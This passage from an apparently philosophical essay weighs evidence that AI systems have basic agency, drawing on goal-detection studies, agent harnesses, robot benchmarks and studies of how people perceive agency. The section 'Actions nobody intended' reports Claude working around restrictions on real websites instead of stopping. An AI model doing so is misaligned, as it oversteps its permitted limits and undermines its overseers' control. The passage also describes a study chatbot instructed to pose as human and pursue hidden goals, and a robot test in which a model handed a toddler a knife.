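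This shows that we can't fully specify a goal by watching behaviour, but we can still learn something about it. We may never know whether a woman went to the bakery for a particular loaf or for whatever was fresh, but we can be confident that she didn't go there for petrol. For basic agency, a rough answer is often enough. Whether the bacterium's swimming is organised around food matters much more than whether its goal is sugar in general or this sugar now. As with the reference frames of Abel and colleagues, the score depends on choices we make first, but once we have made them, the mouse's behaviour can still prove us wrong.

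Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, predicting either mouse requires predicting what it expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit because AI agents usually work among people and other programs. But as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that the quantity doesn't exist.

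Looking inside the system also has problems. Two systems might pursue cheese by completely different internal means, so a probe trained on one could fail on the other. A mouse might also find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it would represent cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard tested the first problem by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then used a separate classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

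That result has limited relevance to GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier received only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined a network's activity while it worked on a particular grid. Sorting points is also an odd example of a goal, and on Butlin's view it isn't one, because the sorter's outputs don't affect its next inputs. The experiment shows that one method of detecting a learned task failed on one kind of network.

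Rajcic and Søgaard's more important point draws on a study in which activity in the brains of mice tracked how far the animals had got through a task rather than the goal itself. An organism can apparently pursue something without a distinct representation of it, and *E. coli* almost certainly does. So if a probe finds no goal inside a language model, we can't conclude that the model falls short of basic agency. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch systems interact in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. They still accept measurement if researchers state their assumptions and apply their methods only where those assumptions hold.

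### What ChatGPT wants

*What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (Goldstein and Lederman 2025) approaches the question through interpretationism. This view, closely related to Dennett's, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) explains that the view allows very simple creatures to have desires and doesn't require consciousness. It also doesn't require that any particular part of the system correspond to a desire. Interpretationists therefore judge whether a system has a desire by its overall pattern of behaviour, and a probe's failure to find the desire inside the system doesn't show that it is absent.

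Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a cake recipe and then for a poem about rain. We could say that it first wanted to write a recipe and then wanted to write a poem, but a single desire to do what the user asks would explain both answers. If it then refuses to explain how to make a poison, we need a more complicated desire or a second one. An interpretationist looks for the simplest set of desires that makes sense of all its answers. If the answers were so erratic that no such set existed, she would have to say that ChatGPT doesn't want anything.

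Whether language models are consistent enough is an open question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find good support for representations under several philosophical theories but regard the evidence about action as inconclusive. The experiments with blocks and grids bear on the second question. A model shows some of the stability that interpretationism requires if it keeps roughly the same place in the ranking from task to task, or if it finds the goal as easily in a rotated grid as in the original.

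It is also unclear what the desires would belong to. A model such as GPT-OSS-20B may be running in thousands of conversations at once. If one user asks for a speech in favour of a new road and another asks for a speech against it, the model as a whole can hardly want to persuade people of both. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states belong to a running copy of the model, to a single conversation or to something else, and cite Goldstein and Lederman among others on the question. The experiments have a similar problem, because their scores average over many separate runs that share no memory. The scores therefore measure the model's general tendencies rather than one agent's pursuit of one goal over time.

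### A test based on how a system processes information

The methods so far look for a goal. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that doesn't involve goals. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system passes its input straight through, perhaps made larger or smaller. A Class II system transforms its input and may remember earlier inputs, but its way of transforming them is fixed. In a Class III system, the way of transforming inputs itself changes because of what the system did before. Leaving out random noise, they write this as

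Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ]

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

where Iₜ is the input at time t, Rₜ is the response, Tₜ is the transformation in force at that time, and G is the rule that updates it. Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent must be in Class III, although not everything in Class III is an agent.

Three simulated devices illustrate the classes; no language model was tested. The first is a thermostat, which responds at once and keeps no trace of the past. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it. Its response lags, but if the input repeats, it settles into a repeating pattern. The third is a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity according to its recent activity, and its response to the same repeating input keeps drifting.

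The condition is attractive because it would let us exclude some systems by measurement, without arguing about their goals. In practice it depends on what we count as part of the system's state, as it did with Menace, the matchbox machine. In the adaptive memristor, two quantities that set the sensitivity change over time according to fixed equations. If we count those quantities as part of the device's state, its transformation never changes and it falls back into Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor this way, counting its changing resistance as a change of state under a fixed law. They object to making agency depend on the observer's frame of reference, yet their own classes seem to need one. The thermostat is also hard to place, because they put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for switching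 something fully on or off.

If a chatbot's conversation is treated as part of its input, the model applies one fixed transformation and is in Class II, so it can't be an agent. If the conversation is treated as part of the system, each reply changes how the system will treat the next message, which puts it in Class III. A bacterium's changing sensitivity to sugar can be described in the same two ways, so the hierarchy is unlikely to separate bacteria from chatbots unless we describe them differently.

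### Which conditions these tests reach

The tests bear most directly on Dennett's standard. Treating GPT-OSS-20B as trying to reach the goal square predicts most of its moves, even when the grid is rotated or a door appears. Without the goal, each of these results would need a separate explanation. The model also passes Floridi's test of interactivity, since its moves change the text it receives next. Whether it passes his tests of autonomy and adaptability depends on the level of description, because it moves only when the software prompts it and its weights stay fixed.

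The locked-door result is the most relevant to Butlin's instrumental view. GPT-OSS-20B fetched a key that was worth nothing in itself, and usually ignored the key when it opened nothing. But Butlin also requires the behaviour to come from learning that was sensitive to such consequences. The model might behave the same way in the grid if it had only read thousands of descriptions of games in which people fetch keys.

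These experiments can't test the enactive conditions, for a different reason. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether a system maintains itself and whether success matters to it, and scores on tower and maze tasks measure neither. The experimenters supplied the goal and could have replaced it by editing one line of the prompt. A model's weights stay the same whether it finds the goal square or spends all its moves in a dead end, and it is equally able to attempt the next grid in either case.

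## Observations of AI systems at work in open surroundings

The grids and towers in those experiments contained only what the researchers had put there. By late 2026, AI systems were working in kitchens, factories and large programs, which are full of things that nobody arranged for a test. Their record there bears on three factual claims from the case against AI agency, namely that AI systems cannot interact in real time, act without direction or adapt. These abilities correspond roughly to interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Because the claims are about what AI systems do rather than what agency requires, they can go out of date.

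### The loop behind an AI agent

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, or scaffolding, that runs the model's commands.

Suppose a shop owner asks such a system to find out why her website has stopped sending order confirmations. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. Observation: the harness gives the model her request, a list of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps.
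2. Reasoning: the model writes out some possible causes and settles on checking the mail log first.
3. Tool call: the model writes a command in a fixed format that names the tool and the file. The harness recognises the format and runs the command.
4. Result: the harness adds the contents of the log to the model's input. The log shows that the mail server rejected a password, and the loop starts again.

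The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a command, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost. If we leave out the random element in the model's choice of words, we can write this as

(rₜ, aₜ) = π_θ(hₜ, m)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

Here h is the history of the session, m is any stored notes, and θ is the model's weights. The model π uses these to produce reasoning r and a command a. The world returns a result o, and the harness adds r, a, and o to the history.

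If the model changes the password and sends a test message, the next log will be different. This is situated interaction, and no person has to read or type anything between the model's actions and that log.

Whether this happens in real time depends on the surroundings. Robots are a harder test because a website changes little during the minute a model takes to choose an action, while a falling plate would already have hit the floor.

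### Language models in robot bodies

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings, and watering plants. The room, lighting and layout changed every time.

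OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode, and Astra never failed on the abacus or the conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

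A low score at laundry shows that a system often interacts clumsily with its surroundings, but it is poor evidence that the system doesn't interact with them at all. The robot's camera view depends on where the model has just moved it, and a model that ignored this could hardly reach the goal in every new room.

Other experiments show that we can infer little from a model's written answers about how it will act when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first by asking them about written hypotheticals and then by having them control a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always good. In the simulations, the same models often failed to understand what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the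 situations to provoke failures, so 30 percent is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the models and situations were the same in both tests, and only the need to act changed, so the comparison is one of the most direct measurements of the gap between skilled output and skilled interaction.

A humanoid also has to make rapid small corrections to stay upright. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, and do much better when they supervise a pretrained controller, a separate network that moves the body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Stanford and Caltech, uses this kind of division on a real G1. It connects GPT Astra to a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen that was new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags on the island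 and threw out cartons of spoiled milk and juice. When a grasp or a step failed, the harness reported this to the model, which could then choose another action.

The language model alone doesn't interact with the kitchen in real time, because the controller does the fast work. But if the candidate for agency is the whole robot, it interacts with the kitchen at two speeds, slowly through the model and quickly through the controller. We likewise say that a person crossed a kitchen even though she didn't choose each muscle contraction.

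Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. Its Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, one model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands of humanoid robots. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. According to a Chinese news report (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026), they succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the company did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they took.

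Without the number of trials, we can't tell how precise the reported success rate is. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 percent. With 1,000 trials and the same observed rate, the range would be about 95 to 97 percent. Either way, the robots were handling real objects on a real line, which is enough to refute the claim that AI systems cannot interact with physical surroundings.

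### Games with no instructions

Jaeger argued that organisms, unlike algorithms, have to work out for themselves what matters. ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests a similar ability. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, explains that the games have no stated rules or goal. A player has to try moves, see what changes, and infer what would count as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts this with the two earlier versions, which measured reasoning in a passive setting.

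Language models at first did badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this surprised OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In one of the games, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness with two settings changed. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move. The other turned on compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a shorter version so that the session can continue. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game, and its overall score tripled.

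Later results show the same dependence on the harness.

| System | Set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system, AVO | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| Tufa Labs' competition entry | Open source, runs offline | 72.56% |

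NVIDIA (2026) published the two results for Claude Opus 5 in August. The lower score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher one from a news report by EconoTimes (2026). Faisal reports the last two rows, which date from December. The set-ups differ too much to rank the results, so it is more useful to compare rows with the same model.

In those pairs the model stays the same while the harness changes, and the score more than triples in one case and rises by 37 points in the other. The ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game therefore belongs to the combination of model and harness, and a sceptic who examines only the model will miss much of it. The results may also partly explain why reasoning models exploring a maze in the earlier case kept returning to dead ends, since a system that loses track of its own reasoning would be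 likely to do that.

This weakens Jaeger's argument without refuting it. The systems did work out what mattered in each game without being told, but the designers had already decided what could happen, what the buttons did and which outcome counted as a win. ARC-AGI-3 shows that an algorithm can discover a goal that someone has hidden, but not that it can find something worth pursuing where nobody has set a goal, as an animal in a forest must.

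### Days of work on one instruction

Acting without direction can mean starting work without a prompt, continuing for a long time without guidance, or choosing one's own goals. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, separate the last from the others by distinguishing autonomy over means from autonomy over ends. A system with autonomy over means works out how to reach a goal that someone else set.

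Software engineering has the most impressive examples. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines of the original a day. Reading them at one line per second would take more than 13 hours. So the engineer can't have directed the work line by line, and Claude must have made most of the small decisions about how to express the old program in the new language.

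People still set the purpose of the Bun port by choosing the project and the target language, and an engineer was there to intervene. The task also suited an AI agent unusually well. A port should behave as the original does, so the old program provides a precise standard for checking the new one. A request for "a better website" comes with no such standard, and an agent might need much more guidance. The port is strong evidence of autonomy over means in a favourable setting, but it provides little evidence about autonomy over ends.

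Such a system is autonomous in Floridi's sense if it can change its state without a stimulus, and whether it can depends on where we draw its boundary. The model does nothing until the harness calls it. But if we count the harness as part of the system, the system prompts itself after every result and needs only its tools' output from outside. A timer in the harness could also start a job each morning without anyone asking. This would give the system only the minimal kind of autonomy that Floridi finds in a pendulum.

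### Actions nobody intended

If AI systems did only what people intended, we might suspect that the direction of their behavior came from their instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Unintended behavior is weak evidence of agency. A thermostat beside a sunny window may leave the rest of the house cold, which the householder didn't intend. Behavior is unintended when it differs from what people expected, so any machine can produce unintended results if its task is badly specified.

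Working around a restriction is better evidence of basic agency, because it is like a walker finding one street closed and taking another. These incidents suggest that Claude's behaviour was organised around completing its task, as basic agency requires.

Bad task specification and agency are therefore compatible explanations. An employee whose manager says "get me the figures by noon" may take them from a colleague's locked drawer. The instruction was careless because it left out what she must not do, but she still acted. The incidents show that Claude had autonomy over how to get around an obstacle and finish a task, but they don't show that it had goals of its own, because a person assigned the task.

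Another possibility is that a model learned particular workarounds from examples and reproduces them whether or not they help. The experiment with the useless keys suggests a way to check. Researchers could give the model the same website and restriction, but a task it can finish without breaking the restriction. If it breaks the restriction anyway, habit is a better explanation than pursuit of the goal. A report of incidents can't settle this because it records what happened in cases that drew attention, not what the model would have done on a different task.

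### Three ways to change

In the equations for the tool loop, the history h, the notes m and the weights θ can all change. These changes differ in how long they last and who makes them. Critics who say that AI systems don't adapt usually mean only that the weights stay fixed after training.

| What changes | Who or what makes the change | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history of the session | The loop itself | Until the session ends, or until compaction drops it | GPT-5.6 Sol keeping its reasoning from move to move |
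| Stored notes, code and other files | The model, if developers give it storage | Until someone or something deletes them | The humanoid robot's practice notes |
| The weights | Usually engineers | Until the next round of training | Training a robot's model before a factory trial |

When a system's behavior changes within a session because of its history, Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation. They attribute it to language models and rank it below parametric and reflective adaptation. In parametric adaptation, a system updates the rule that connects situations to actions, as when a robotic gripper revises its grip after failures. In reflective adaptation, a system reconsiders how it learns, as a human being does. A thermostat doesn't adapt at all on their account, because its thresholds are fixed. *E. coli*'s recovering sensitivity to sugar would probably count as contextual,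 since the cell returns to the same rule each time.

The humanoid test was designed around the second kind of change, which happens through notes. Before the scored episodes of each task, Artificial Analysis gave the model five practice episodes in different scenes. It kept only the files the model had written, including notes and code, and started each scored episode with a fresh copy of them, so anything the model carried over from practice had to be in those files. *HomeBody* stores images of places the robot has been. When a user asked the robot to fetch medicine that was out of view, it used the stored images to find the medicine.

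Notes of this kind can meet Butlin's requirement for learning, which is that a system change its responses because of what its earlier responses led to. Adler's mutant bacteria did not do this with galactose. Suppose a model practises with the kettle, spills half the water, and writes a note to tilt it more slowly. In the next room it reads the note and pours more slowly. Its weights have not changed, but the system now responds to a kettle differently because of what happened last time.

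If the candidate for agency is the whole system that wrote the note, kept it and acted on it, it's hard to see why basic agency should depend on whether the system stores what it learns in a file or in its weights. A critic can object that the model only reads a longer input, as it would if a person had written the note. This is true of the model, and it would matter if the model alone were the candidate. Where the system stores what it learns may still affect its capability, because a written note can hold "tilt slowly" much more easily than the feel of a slippery plate.

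Changes to the weights are larger but still mostly come from engineers. The chief executive of Apptronik, which builds the robots in the Mercedes-Benz trial, said that a few weeks of further training had markedly improved performance, and that it fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier baseline, success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 percent, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 percent. These figures compare one model with the next, so they don't show that a robot gets better at sweeping by doing it.

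The time between versions is shrinking. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a smaller model in July that can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. A robot that collected that data and started the training itself would be adapting in the strongest sense, but when engineers choose when to train it and on what, the process is closer to teaching.

Continual learning is the goal of building systems that keep learning throughout their use. A well-known obstacle is that training a network on new material can erase what it learned before. Developers also have reason to be cautious because thousands of users may share one set of weights, so learning from one user's mistakes would change the system for everyone. Van Duijn and colleagues list continual learning among the reasons AI agents need memory, and they describe a shift in the field from learning during training toward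 learning during use. So far, deployed systems have made this shift mostly through notes and longer histories. There are exceptions in research, and Faisal credits part of the progress in the 2026 ARC competition to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to the problem it is solving.

AI systems with memory therefore do adapt, although a typical deployed system does not change its own weights as it works.

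### How much people still supply

Almost all these cases became public because somebody chose to show them. *HomeBody*'s two demonstrations show that a robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, but not how often it would succeed. Engineers whose AI agent made a mess of a large program are less likely to write about it than Sumner was. Bhamidipaty and colleagues selected in the opposite direction by looking for failures. Selection is harmless when testing the claim that AI systems *cannot* do something, since one clear success refutes it, but it matters a great deal for any claim about how reliably they do it.

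Another difficulty is human preparation. Robots commonly learn household tasks from demonstrations. A roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that someone guides the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times before a model learns to do it alone. People also write the harness, select the tools and build the controllers. When Claude Opus 5 goes from 30 to 100 percent because NVIDIA changed the system around it, NVIDIA's engineers deserve some of the credit.

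Preparation doesn't rule out agency, just as years of schooling don't make an adult's actions those of her teachers. But it makes it hard to tell how much of a system's success comes from responding to its surroundings and how much was in place before it started. To separate the two, researchers could let an AI agent do a job normally, then run it again while feeding it the tool results recorded from the first run, whatever it does this time. A system following a prepared script would carry on much as before, while one responding to consequences should soon notice that its commands no longer have their usual effects, and should investigate or change its approach. The ARC-AGI-3 results compare harnesses with the model held fixed, but they don't include this control, and neither the Bun port nor the factory trial was an experiment.

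### What the observations leave untouched

Formosa and colleagues describe a system that only responds to prompts, learns nothing from what happens to it and has no two-way exchange with an environment. That description still fits a plain chatbot reasonably well, but it no longer fits AI agents. Anyone who wants to deny basic agency to the systems of late 2026 needs premises that would still hold for more capable systems.

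One such premise concerns the source of goals. Mercedes-Benz wanted the brackets in order, and Sumner wanted Bun written in Rust. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where nobody states the goal, somebody set the system to work on the games. Better performance doesn't change this. The premise has a weakness, though, because natural selection also gave the bacterium its tendencies.

A robot that sorts brackets for a month does no self-maintenance in that time. It does not rebuild its worn joints, and sorting the brackets badly would not make the joints wear out faster.

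Compaction is one feature of current systems that comes a little closer to what enactivists have in mind. In a very long session, the system keeps what it has learned only by carrying it into each shortened version of the history. The record therefore persists through the system's own activity, somewhat like the habits that Barandiaran and Almendros think might sustain themselves. But the harness triggers compaction, and losing the record leaves the model and the computer intact and ready to start again.

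The other is self-modification, which van Duijn and colleagues include among advanced designs for AI agents. An AI agent that can rewrite half a million lines of somebody else's program could presumably rewrite its own harness, and would then be making some of the parts that make it work, as a cell does. An enactivist would ask whether the harness needed rewriting. A cell has to keep replacing its enzymes because they break down, but software doesn't break down when left alone, so an agent that never rewrote its harness would run just as well the next day.

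## Studies of why people see agency in AI output

Someone who watches a robot search a kitchen for medicine may feel sure that it is trying to find the medicine. That feeling is weaker evidence of agency if people easily have it about things that aren't trying to do anything.

### A fight between two triangles

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film lasting about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs that the experimenters shifted a little between exposures.

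The first group of 34 was asked only to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living things, usually people and in two cases birds. In a typical account, a man plans to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and they agreed closely about what the people were like. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully". A third group of 44 answered some of the same questions about the film played backwards. All but two saw human actions, although their stories had much less in common.

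Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film were apparently looking for the source of each movement. When the large triangle and the door move together, the picture alone doesn't show which is moving the other, but everyone said that the triangle moved the door. Heider and Simmel explain that the triangle also moves by itself elsewhere in the film, whereas the door never does. This cue is close to the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, but the triangle was a piece of cardboard and did not cause any of the movement.

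An impression is good evidence of agency only if agents produce it much more often than other things do. Here, cardboard produced it in 33 of 34 viewers. Even if a real agent moving in the same way would have produced it in every viewer, the ratio would be

1 / (33/34) ≈ 1.03

so the impression should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the thing on the screen is an agent. The ratio is usually much better outside the laboratory, since most cardboard lies still.

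Heider and Simmel arranged the movements in their film as a fight, an escape and a chase, so viewers who explained the movements by purposes were partly right, but they mistakenly attributed those purposes to the triangles. A chatbot's user could easily make a similar mistake by attributing to the chatbot purposes that came from the writers of its training text.

One explanation for these false alarms is evolutionary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes Justin Barrett's idea that people detect agents too readily because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one only wastes a moment. Freire and colleagues think that language now triggers a similar response, which they call linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

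### Where surveys place robots and chatbots

People can see one kind of mental capacity in a thing without seeing another. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared pairs of characters. The 13 characters included a frog, a baby, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Most of the surveys asked about a mental capacity, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. The answers varied along two dimensions, experience (which included hunger, fear and pain) and agency (which included self-control, memory and planning). God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

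According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kismet's agency score fell between those of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, while its experience score was about the same as a dead woman's. Respondents were choosing which character was *more* capable, so the agency score doesn't show that they thought Kismet could plan well, or even at all. The score still seems high for a robot that communicated by gaze, posture and babbling, but the description that Gray and colleagues supplied already more or less presented Kismet as an agent, saying that it perceives people's social signals and delivers "his own signals" back.

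Ladak and colleagues then ran a survey that included newer systems. They asked 975 people in the United States to each rate 13 of 26 entities on how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and exercise self-control. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. The 14 AI systems all scored below an ant, ranging from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero and the board-game program AlphaZero scored somewhat higher than ChatGPT and the other chatbots.

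So the systems that converse fluently did not get the highest agency ratings. But participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity, and they may have rated the descriptions rather than the entities. The sentences about Cicero mentioned negotiation and deceptive strategies, while those about ChatGPT mentioned answering questions. Basic agency also doesn't require planning or self-control. Neither survey included a bacterium, so we don't know whether the public would rank one above a Go program, as Formosa and colleagues do.

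### What raises the impression in conversation

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 participants, mostly young adults, each interact 18 times with a chatbot whose hidden instructions varied. For about half the participants, the instructions set how warm and how competent the chatbot should seem. Going from the least to the most warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Competence, which included coherence, had no detectable effect on human-likeness but mattered most for trust.

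*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern when 123 people judged 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Passages of self-reflection or expressed emotion made the model seem more conscious, and a heavy emphasis on knowledge made it seem less so. In both experiments, displays of skill did little to make a chatbot seem like a person. But agency is different from human-likeness and consciousness. Ladak and colleagues' participants saw more agency in an ant than in ChatGPT, though few people would call an ant human-like.

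The evidence on first-person speech is mixed. Reviewers often list phrases such as "I think" among the cues that make a chatbot seem like an agent, but Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which the word "I" did not raise anthropomorphism overall. The words that follow "I" may matter more than the pronoun itself.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied perceived agency directly. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to present itself as human. In some weeks, they instructed it to pursue a topic in depth even if the user tried to change it, and in others to switch topics at random and "get bored". Persistence made Day seem more intentional and left some users feeling pushed, while the sudden changes of topic looked like deliberate attempts to take over. Six of the 22 also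 saw agency in its memory of earlier chats. The researchers switched strategies by date and had no version without a strategy, so the study is better evidence of what people noticed than of how much each feature contributed.

At the end, Yun and colleagues showed participants Day's hidden goals and the profiles it had built of them. This changed how all 22 saw the chatbot. Some felt more in control, and others felt they had been talking to a puppet. The users who had suspected an agenda were right, because before each session one language model read the whole chat history and wrote goals for the conversation, which a second model received with every message.

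### Words that suggest an agent

People can attribute agency to a system before seeing it do anything. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that simply describing an AI system as autonomous or sentient can prompt people to see a mind in it. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people also attribute more mind to a robot after imagining someone treating it kindly. Since imagining this doesn't change the robot, the increase can't be evidence about the robot.

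The word "agent" may work in the same way, and it no longer has a settled technical meaning that could correct the impression. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* collects some current definitions. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide what a program does next. A program that uses a model to classify an email as a complaint or an order, and then forwards it to one of two departments, would be an agent under LangChain's definition but probably not under Anthropic's. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

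The paper's remedy is to require that an agent have lasting, measurable effects on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. These requirements would make the word "agent" more useful to engineers but wouldn't bring it closer to basic agency, since they would exclude a bacterium, which doesn't plan.

Grammar also contributes to the impression of agency. Freire and colleagues point out that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something. Verbs like "says" are hard to avoid, and even Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that ChatGPT is an agent, describe it as able to hold a conversation.

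### Agency as something people grant

If wording and context affect attributions this much, agency may not be inside the system. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is not a property that anyone could locate or measure in an individual. People settle what counts as an agent through their dealings with it and with each other, and the answer can change with the observer or the legal setting. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency". Researchers can instead study "social licensing", the process by which people come to treat something as an agent they can hold to account.

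This differs from the better-known relational view of the sociologist Bruno Latour, who located agency in networks of people and things. For Latour, anything that makes a difference is an actor, even a door closer or a mug. Timaite and Castelle think his view neglects power, because crediting things with agency can hide the people responsible for them.

Their concern about responsibility is reasonable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI was involved in some harm, such as the loss of a company's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36 percent assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had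 blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company that had deployed it. Part of this was only a proportional increase in everyone's share, but in 26 judgements the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

Blaming an AI system was only weakly correlated with seeing AI as an agent (0.12), and the data were compatible with no correlation. But Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about agency in the AI systems they used every day, not in the system on trial, so the study may have missed a stronger connection.

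The main difficulty with the relational view is that it doesn't account for the difference between a bacterium and a stone. In Latour's version, both are actors, since a stone in a shoe changes how someone walks. In Timaite and Castelle's version, the difference would have to come from how people treat them. But bacteria swam toward food long before people existed, and stones would not start doing so if a community held them to account.

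Timaite and Castelle could reply that they have replaced the question of what agency is with the question of how people come to attribute it. That is a good question, but answering it can't show that AI systems lack basic agency. Replacing the question also weakens their criticism of the industry. If a company persuaded everyone to treat its product as an agent, by their account the product would be one. Timaite and Castelle could object that the company was escaping blame, but not that the public was wrong about the product.

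### Useful and illusory attributions

Dennett's account of the intentional stance treats the usefulness of attributing a goal to a system as part of what it means for the system to have that goal. This gives observers a role without making agency a matter of opinion. A survey can't show that an attribution is useful, because thousands of people may share one that predicts nothing.

A useful attribution of agency should predict what happens in situations other than the one that suggested it. A viewer who thinks the large triangle wants to catch the disc can predict quite a lot while the film runs. But if someone erased the disc, the triangle would make the same movements, whereas a real pursuer would stop or start searching. A useful attribution should also predict better than a description that mentions no goal, and formal measures such as MacDermott and colleagues' are meant to quantify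 this difference.

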